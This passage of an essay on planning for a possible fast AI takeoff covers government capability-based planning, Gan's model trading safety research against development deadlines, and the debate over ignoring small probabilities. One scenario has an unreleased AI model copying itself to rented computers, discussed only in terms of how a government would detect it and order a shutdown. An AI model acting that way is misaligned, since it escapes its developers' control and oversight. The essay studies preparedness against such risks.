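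Sarma and colleagues also want governments to reconsider their plans when concrete signs appear, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, which would be an early sign of a takeoff. But they don't want such signs to trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. It is easier for a government to agree to a review than to an automatic response, though in a fast takeoff the review would use up some of the time left to act.

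The weakness of this advice, as they acknowledge, is that many of the preparations would not be ready if AGI came within one to four years. They conclude that governments should start at once and put the quickest measures first. A testing centre that takes five years to build is useful in many futures but wouldn't help if takeoff began in two years.

### Preparing abilities instead of predicting crises

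Governments can do this in more detail with *capability-based planning*, which defence and emergency planners already use. The capabilities meant here are the government's, not the AI's. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. In one of its scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Planners can ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and whether the law would allow the government to order a shutdown, all without knowing how likely the scenario is.

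They began with 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, they varied three features within each kind. For loss of control, these were whether the AI had improved itself, whether many or few people had access to it, and whether the harm was tangible. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, and rated them by asking:

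- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would it do to others?

The ratings can support several decision rules. A cautious government might choose whatever helps in most scenarios and rarely does harm. Another might prepare only for the worst scenarios, or make sure it has every ability that has no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues call the last rule minimax, although it differs from the textbook rules of that name.

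So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they stress that the results are illustrative. Mobilizing government institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this holds up, a government could start with those two before deciding how much risk it will accept. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios, while the ability to cut off a deployed AI qualified in 32 percent, more than any other.

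For a fast takeoff, the findings about preparation matter most. The team judged that governments would usually need to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with only 11 might still fail.

The method leaves out probabilities, but it still isn't neutral. Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which an ability is useful, so each scenario has the same weight, and a planner who lists more fast-takeoff scenarios gives fast takeoff more weight. Their scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. In the invented table, equal weights would give fast takeoff a probability of 33 percent. Plan 2 would then be clearly better, with an average loss of about 24 points against 38.

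### Promising both safety and speed

A government that slows AI development may have to promise both that the risk will stay low and that the country won't fall too far behind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so the government wants a policy that works at every level of productivity it can't rule out. Gan applies this worst-case reasoning only to research productivity and uses fixed numbers in the rest of the model.

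Gan models the period from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, an AI company devotes 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to making AI more capable, and 5 percent to safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, and more capable AI also makes research faster, so progress accelerates. The period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress happens in the last three.

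Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having the current model in use for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Both exclude the effect of any protection. *h* rises as AI becomes more capable. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger of the steps, because the company still has to take all of them, and it prolongs the danger from models in use. Extra time therefore helps only if the company uses it to learn enough.

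The model's ceiling allows three companies together about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe per month, or about 1.6 percent each. This is somewhat looser than the 1 percent that Lifland and colleagues proposed. The deadline for each stage of progress is 12 months after it would come at full speed, because a rival might need about a year to catch up. The whole period can therefore last at most 30 months.

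Gan first calculates how much safety knowledge is needed to stay under the ceiling. It must cut the final model's unprotected hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the whole reduction about 17 months. If research were only 57 percent as productive, the reduction would take all 30 months, and at any lower productivity the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

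This minimum is too generous, because a company that spent everything on safety would never develop the final model. Gan therefore proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. At each stage it has four times as much computing power as it would have had without the delay, so it needs only an eighth of its computing power for capabilities research instead of half. The rest goes to safety research.

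Learn-then-replay meets both guarantees if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, the model doesn't show whether any policy can. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development. At 69 percent of that productivity, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance, which is far above a 1 percent limit on total risk.

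This hurts the customers, who receive nothing until month 30. Gan estimates that they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year figure is low because AI services become far more valuable later. That figure also depends on the company's computing power continuing to double every six months, even though the company would have no customers to pay for it for two and a half years.

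A government with better evidence could choose a policy that gives up less value. If it knew that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the company could spend 7.5 months learning and keep serving customers afterwards. This policy would lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe at that productivity would again be 8 percent. Measuring how much safety research reduces risk could therefore be very valuable, even without a better estimate of takeoff speed.

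### Judgements in place of measurements

The main inputs to this model are assumed rather than measured. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the year of delay come from an example by Lifland and colleagues, who offered the takeoff length only for illustration. They also supposed that safety cases could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the result of a 12-month pause at the beginning, and calculates that for the pause to work that well, each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Someone who thinks the pause would achieve less should assume a lower figure.

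Some of the conclusions hold even if these judgements change a lot. If full-speed development carries a 5 percent risk instead of 75, and the government tightens the ceiling in proportion, the 57 and 69 percent limits stay the same. But they depend on early safety research remaining useful for later AI. If half the knowledge became obsolete as AI advanced, learn-then-replay would need research to be slightly more productive than Gan assumes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had the same worry about safety research done long before a takeoff.

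Gan also tests simpler policies in ten versions of the model, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to later AI models, and whether danger continues after takeoff. In each version, full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and every policy in the table below uses a year of delay. The last column applies minimax regret to Gan's results, comparing each policy with the best one tested in the same version.

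| Policy | Smallest fall in risk | Largest fall in risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause capabilities research for a year and do safety research instead | 21 points | 68 points | 10 points |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 15 points | 71 points | 6 points |
| Lag before using new models for research | −12 points | 36 points | 52 points |
| Risk ceiling, slowing down whenever the limit is reached | −25 points | 74 points | 83 points |

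A negative number means that the policy increases the risk. Maximin favours the pause and minimax regret favours the minimum shares, but both policies help in every version. The ceiling can reduce the risk most, but it increases the risk if safety research is unproductive. The company then has to slow down so much that it spends many extra months with dangerous models, and the lower monthly risk adds up to a higher total. This is evidence against relying on a monthly ceiling alone, but weaker evidence against ceilings in general, since learn-then-replay keeps the same ceiling by preparing earlier.

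Lifland and colleagues liked the lag because it gives people more time late in takeoff. In Gan's model, AI is most dangerous then, so the extra time is harmful unless people learn enough from it. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points. An early year-long pause still lowers it by about 5 points, because the company later has more computing power and passes through the dangerous stages faster. Gan's result assumes that a step to a more capable AI is no more dangerous when the company takes it quickly. Someone who agrees with Davidson's objection to Plan A, that stored-up computing power makes a takeoff more dangerous, should reject that assumption.

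A government could also adjust its policy as it learns. In Gan's summary, *Technology Speed Limits* (Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways in which evidence of a technology's dangers might reach society. Gan's own analysis deals with a different unknown, how much protection research provides. An adaptive limit seems well suited to a slow takeoff, in which a government can observe each generation of AI before setting the limit for the next. In a fast takeoff, it would be subject to the same delays as an if-then plan unless it began low.

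### Delayed benefits and a lost lead

Robust plans do worse in scenarios where nothing would have gone wrong. In the invented table, Plan 2 loses 15 points in a slow takeoff. Suppose 3 of these points represent catastrophe risk and 12 represent delayed benefits, such as cures that arrive too late for some patients. A planner who valued those benefits half as much would count a loss of 9 points, and would prefer Plan 2 once the probability of a fast takeoff exceeded about 5 percent, instead of 13. People who accept the same forecast may therefore choose different plans. Gan avoids this problem by reporting lost services and catastrophe risk separately, but a government choosing a policy must still weigh one against the other.

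The benefits that a precaution prevents are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because of a badly designed rule, whereas a disaster would be obvious. Rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and hold back the use of AI for defence. If a planner compares every precaution with a catastrophe, almost any spending will seem justified. The planner can avoid this by asking how much each precaution lowers the risk. For example, a precaution that adds 3 points of loss in every scenario but prevents 10 points of loss in a fast takeoff is worthwhile only if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 30 percent.

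The loss to customers also depends on how long takeoff lasts, so a policy that is tolerable if takeoff is fast may cause very large losses if it is slow. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, customers under learn-then-replay lose 43 percent of services over five years instead of 13 percent, because they have to wait until month 48.

Slowing down can also let a less careful rival take the lead. If fast takeoff has a probability of 25 percent, Plan 2 has an expected loss of about 22 points and Plan 1 about 29. If the AI of a rival that overtook during Plan 2 would bring an expected loss of 60 points, Plan 2 would be better only if the chance of being overtaken was below about 18 percent. Gan doesn't model what the rival does, and treats the year of delay as a fixed limit. When safety research is half as productive as assumed, keeping the simple version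 of the ceiling takes 25 months of delay. A government would then have to give up either the ceiling or the lead, and it might not discover which until it had used most of the year.

### Which scenarios are on the list

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but they depend heavily on which scenarios the planner includes. Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario to the invented table, in which a slowdown breaks down suddenly and several countries race ahead with the computers they have accumulated. Plan 1 loses 20 points in this scenario and Plan 2 loses 95. Both rules now favour Plan 1, because Plan 2 has the larger worst loss and the larger maximum regret. The new scenario would determine the choice under both rules even if its probability were 1 percent, when it would change either plan's expected loss by less than a point.

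Emergency planners have had this problem. Of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used to plan for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting list of abilities was skewed towards terrorism. They vary their own scenarios systematically so that others can see what they left out, but admit that a different team would have drawn up a different set.

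Gan's guarantee has a similar gap because it covers every productivity above the lower limit but treats the length of takeoff as known. Suppose full-speed development took six months instead of 18, and the final model were just as dangerous. With a year's delay, the company would have 18 months instead of 30 to gain the safety knowledge it needed. Research would then have to be at least 96 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even if the company spent nothing on making AI more capable. A government that had established only that research was 70 percent as productive could promise both safety and speed in an 18-month takeoff, but would have to break one of those promises in a six-month takeoff.

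## When an unlikely scenario may be set aside

Every planner has to leave out some scenarios, because anyone can imagine more disasters than a company or government has time to study. The simplest rule is to ignore every scenario whose probability is below some cut-off. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule can be rational. They mostly argue about probabilities far smaller than anyone's estimate for a fast takeoff, but planners can make the same mistakes with larger probabilities.

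### Pascal's mugging

Without a probability cut-off, a planner who minimises expected loss can end up preparing for the most far-fetched scenario anyone proposes, because a large enough disaster has a huge expected loss however small its probability.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal answers that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*,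 and wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the mugger's magic with a threat of human extinction. A stranger in a pub says that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He adds that the brewery behind one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines and needs £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying him a pint might save humanity. A safety team that accepted this reasoning would spend its budget on whoever described the largest disaster.

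Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. People often defend maximising expected value by pointing out that gains and losses average out over many choices. Monton replies that a person lives only once and makes too few choices for gambles with a tiny chance of winning to pay off. Someone who kept accepting them would almost certainly end up poor and gain nothing in return.

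Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) takes the opposite view. Wilkinson finds Monton's argument reasonable for someone who cares only about their own life, but less so in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of so many people that even gambles with low odds will eventually succeed. This reply works well for small dangers, since some disasters will happen if many people each ignore one, but less well for human extinction, which would leave no later gambles to make up for the loss.

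Wilkinson also has an argument that doesn't depend on averages. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again, in return for a vastly larger number of lives, seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet if each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that at some step no number of extra lives could make up for losing a millionth of the chance.

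Wilkinson concedes that some people will think this a minor drawback. But he also objects that it makes judgements absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. With a cut-off of one in a million, for example, a scenario just above that level counts in full and one just below it counts for nothing, though nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to extravagant gambles or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe versions of the problem that involve bad outcomes as well as gains.

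### Where the proposed cut-offs lie

A planner doesn't have to settle this dispute if a scenario's probability is well above every cut-off anyone has seriously proposed. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes three. The naturalist Buffon chose the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, since reasonable people usually ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, a difference that would worry nobody. Monton uses roughly the chance of tossing tails 50 times in a row, but thinks people may reasonably choose different cut-offs.

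The table compares these with some of the engineering limits discussed earlier:

| Cut-off or limit | Level | How many times larger a 1% chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About 1,400 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | About 20 trillion |
| Reactor core damage, American benchmark, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Death of a member of the public, British "broadly acceptable" level, per year | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
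| One type of aircraft failure, per flight hour | 1 in a billion | 10 million |

The philosophers asked when a probability is too small to matter whatever the stakes, while engineers decide how much risk may remain when the possible harm is limited. Engineers also measure risk over time. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year may have about a 3 in a million yearly chance of one type of failure, far higher than the probability Monton would ignore.

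For a disaster that could kill everyone, the engineers' limits would have to be much stricter. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. There were 6.5 billion people alive at the time, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million.

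A 1, 5 or 20 percent probability of a fast takeoff is far above all these levels. Even at 1 percent, a plan that failed in 90 percent of fast takeoffs would carry a 0.9 percent risk of catastrophe. Kosonen writes that people should not ignore even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging for the same reason. It compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

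People often treat a 1 percent chance as if it were zero. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. He calls this "clearly foolish". Putting the chance of a fast takeoff at 1 percent is not by itself a good reason to work on something else, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

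A sceptic could reply that the relevant probability is the chance that a particular precaution will make a difference, which may be much smaller. Suppose a fast takeoff, if one occurs, has a 10 percent chance of beginning at a certain company, and a precaution would cut the company's chance of failure in that case from 90 to 80 percent. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 1 percent, the precaution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is Buffon's cut-off. At 5 percent the chance is 1 in 2,000, and at 20 percent it is 1 in 500.

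For a single employee of the company, the chance could be thousands of times smaller. Kosonen therefore considers whether people should judge what they can achieve together instead of what each can achieve alone. If ten companies in the same position all rejected the precaution because 1 in 10,000 is too small to matter, they would together give up a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

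### Splitting a scenario into variants

A cut-off can also fail because of how planners divide scenarios. If a planner split a fast takeoff with a probability of 5 percent into ten variants of 0.5 percent each, every variant would fall below a 1 percent cut-off and the whole scenario could be set aside. A risk limit applied to each scenario separately can fail in the same way.

Anyone could make the risk of an asteroid impact look negligible by treating extinction between one and two o'clock on January 4, 2055, as a separate outcome from extinction an hour later. Kosonen calls this the *Outcome Individuation Problem*. The most obvious remedy she considers is to count two outcomes as different only if someone would prefer one to the other. All the ways of reaching the same catastrophe then count as one outcome, and the planner compares their combined probability with the cut-off for setting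 a scenario aside.

This works for deciding whether catastrophe as a whole is too unlikely to matter, but a planner who wants to improve the plan still needs separate scenarios. The planner can reasonably group variants that would defeat the plan in the same way. For example, if a developer relies on finding and correcting mistakes, all takeoffs too fast to allow corrections belong in one group, whichever company leads.

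Planners can also define a scenario too broadly. Suppose a plan would work in an 11-month takeoff but not in an overnight one. If the planner combines both into one scenario with a probability of 25 percent, an overnight takeoff will look far more likely than it is. The critic and DragonGod argued on LessWrong about a very abrupt takeoff, so a forecast for takeoffs of up to a year couldn't have settled their dispute.

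### Many small dangers

Grouping doesn't help when the dangers really are different. Suppose a planner ignores 100 independent dangers that each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095

The plan therefore carries a 9.5 percent risk from dangers that each looked too unlikely to consider. A count of 100 is plausible, since Shlegeris guesses the same number in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* for the unlikely dangers that AI developers face. But he gives no probability for each, and the combined risk depends heavily on it. At 0.001 percent each, the combined risk would be only about 0.1 percent.

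A planner can keep small dangers from adding up unnoticed by limiting the combined probability of all the dangers left out. If the limit is 0.5 percent and there are 100 dangers of 0.1 percent each, the planner may ignore about five and must address the other 95 or show that they are less likely than they seem.

Preparing for each danger separately would be hopeless, but one precaution may work against many. Suppose a tested way to shut down training would prevent 20 of the 100 catastrophes. The combined risk would fall from 9.5 to 7.7 percent. A planner who considered the dangers one at a time would never see a benefit larger than 0.1 percentage points and might reject the precaution. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly defends wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce an overall risk, but it denies that this would justify every sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit.

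Setting a small probability to zero also makes free precautions look worthless. Kosonen compares a gamble that pays $1 million in one very unlikely case, and otherwise nothing, with a gamble that never pays anything. The first is better, but someone who ignores the unlikely case will see no difference. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly objects that people who exclude a possibility will refuse every bet on it, however good the terms. A developer could make this mistake by declining a free safeguard, or by overlooking that a new product makes an ignored scenario ten times as likely. It is safer to keep the scenario's estimated probability on record and decide only that it doesn't justify any spending for now.

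### When the argument may be wrong

So far the probabilities have been given numbers, but a planner usually gets a low number from somebody's argument, which may be mistaken. Ord and colleagues point out that a report putting the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk *if its argument is sound*. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the full probability is

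P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*X* | *A*) is the report's own figure. The second term of the sum is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose an analyst argues that the chance of an overnight takeoff ending in catastrophe is one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in 2,000. That is 500 times the analyst's figure and five times Buffon's cut-off. Almost all of this probability comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so checking the argument would be more useful than refining the original estimate.

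A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

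Safety reports for particle colliders show how much a possible error in the analysis can matter. One analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of an American collider destroying the Earth was less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

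The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety analysis. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the opposite. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flaw doesn't always mean the danger was underestimated. Later, a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At that level the number is almost no guide to the actual risk, which depends on whether the physics behind it is right.

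Ord and colleagues recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In Luuk's argument against a takeoff of a few weeks, the theory is that intelligence can't shorten the time needed to test ideas, the model represents researchers by how often they pick the best idea, and the calculations are the simulations. Suppose a planner is 90 percent confident in the theory, 80 percent confident in the model if the theory is right, and 99 percent confident in the calculations. The chance that all three are adequate is then about 71 percent, and rechecking the simulations would hardly raise it.

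A second, independent argument helps much more. If two arguments each imply a risk of one in a million, and each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With the same 5 percent risk if both fail, the overall probability falls from one in 2,000 to about one in 170,000. The most thorough study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that black holes would decay, and that even if they didn't, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two takeoff forecasts from researchers who share assumptions would provide much less reassurance. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

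### How much the correction matters for takeoff

This correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. Ord and colleagues note that it might raise a 10 percent estimate only to 10.001 percent. But that assumes a flaw is very unlikely, as it may be in physics. Forecasts of takeoff are much less reliable.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 1 percent, the low end of one LessWrong commenter's range. If there is a 20 percent chance that their reasoning is wrong, and they would then accept a figure of 25 percent from the published forecasts, their overall estimate should be 5.8 percent. Someone who started at 5 percent would end at 9 percent. An estimate of 20 percent could fall to 17 percent or rise to 26 percent, depending on whether the right figure, if the reasoning is wrong, is 5 percent or 50 percent.

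Low estimates need the most checking. A planner who sets a fast takeoff aside because its probability is 1 percent is assuming that the argument for that estimate is right and that a 1 percent risk is small enough to ignore, which few people would defend. An error of several percentage points matters less if the estimate is 20 percent, because the planner will have to prepare for a fast takeoff anyway.

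The possibility of error doesn't make every imagined disaster worth preparing for. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that since there is no plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. The same reasoning applies to many Pascal's muggings. Fast takeoff is different because forecasters can describe how it might happen and measure some of the steps. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that it is sometimes reasonable to round very low probabilities down to zero, but rounding down is hard to justify for a scenario with a known mechanism and published estimates above 20 percent.

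### Reasons for leaving a scenario out

A planner can have good reasons to leave out a scenario that is above any cut-off, or to include one below it. Paté-Cornell's requirement that ignoring a rare disaster should be an explicit decision means little unless outsiders can check the reasons. Four of these are reasonable, and each needs different evidence:

| Reason for leaving the scenario out | What the plan should disclose |
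|---|---|
| It adds little to total risk | Its probability, the plan's failure rate in it, the chance that the argument behind these figures is wrong, and the combined risk of everything left out |
| No affordable measure would change the outcome | The measures considered, what each would cost and achieve, and the risk that remains |
| Somebody else covers it | Who has agreed to do what, evidence that they can do it in time, and what happens if they don't |
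| The planner is watching for it | The warning sign, how often the planner checks for it, how long a response takes, and who can order one |

An overnight takeoff with a one in 2,000 chance of ending in catastrophe adds 0.05 percentage points to total risk. A developer with a 1 percent limit on total risk could leave it out on the first ground if the other omissions were also small.

The second reason justifies not spending money on a scenario, but it doesn't remove the risk. If a fast takeoff has a 5 percent probability, the plan would fail in 90 percent of those cases, and no affordable measure would help, then the scenario still adds 4.5 percentage points to total risk. A developer that can't reduce this figure can still decide not to build the system. It should also say what it means by affordable, since delaying a product by six months may be too expensive for the company but have little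 effect on everyone else.

Relying on somebody else is reasonable only as far as they are reliable. Suppose a developer expects the government to shut down its data centres in a fast takeoff, and the shutdown has a 70 percent chance of happening in time and preventing the catastrophe. The developer's failure rate would then fall from 90 to 27 percent. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 20 percent, the scenario would still add 5.4 percentage points to total risk. Several developers may also rely on the same small agency, which might only be able to deal with one at a time. The agency may also assume that the developers have their own safeguards.

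Watching for a scenario works best when the scenario develops slowly. A developer can safely wait to prepare for a stall in AI progress, for example, because it would have years to adjust. In a takeoff of a few months, testing and responding could take up all the time, so the developer could postpone only precautions that it could put in place within days of the first warning.
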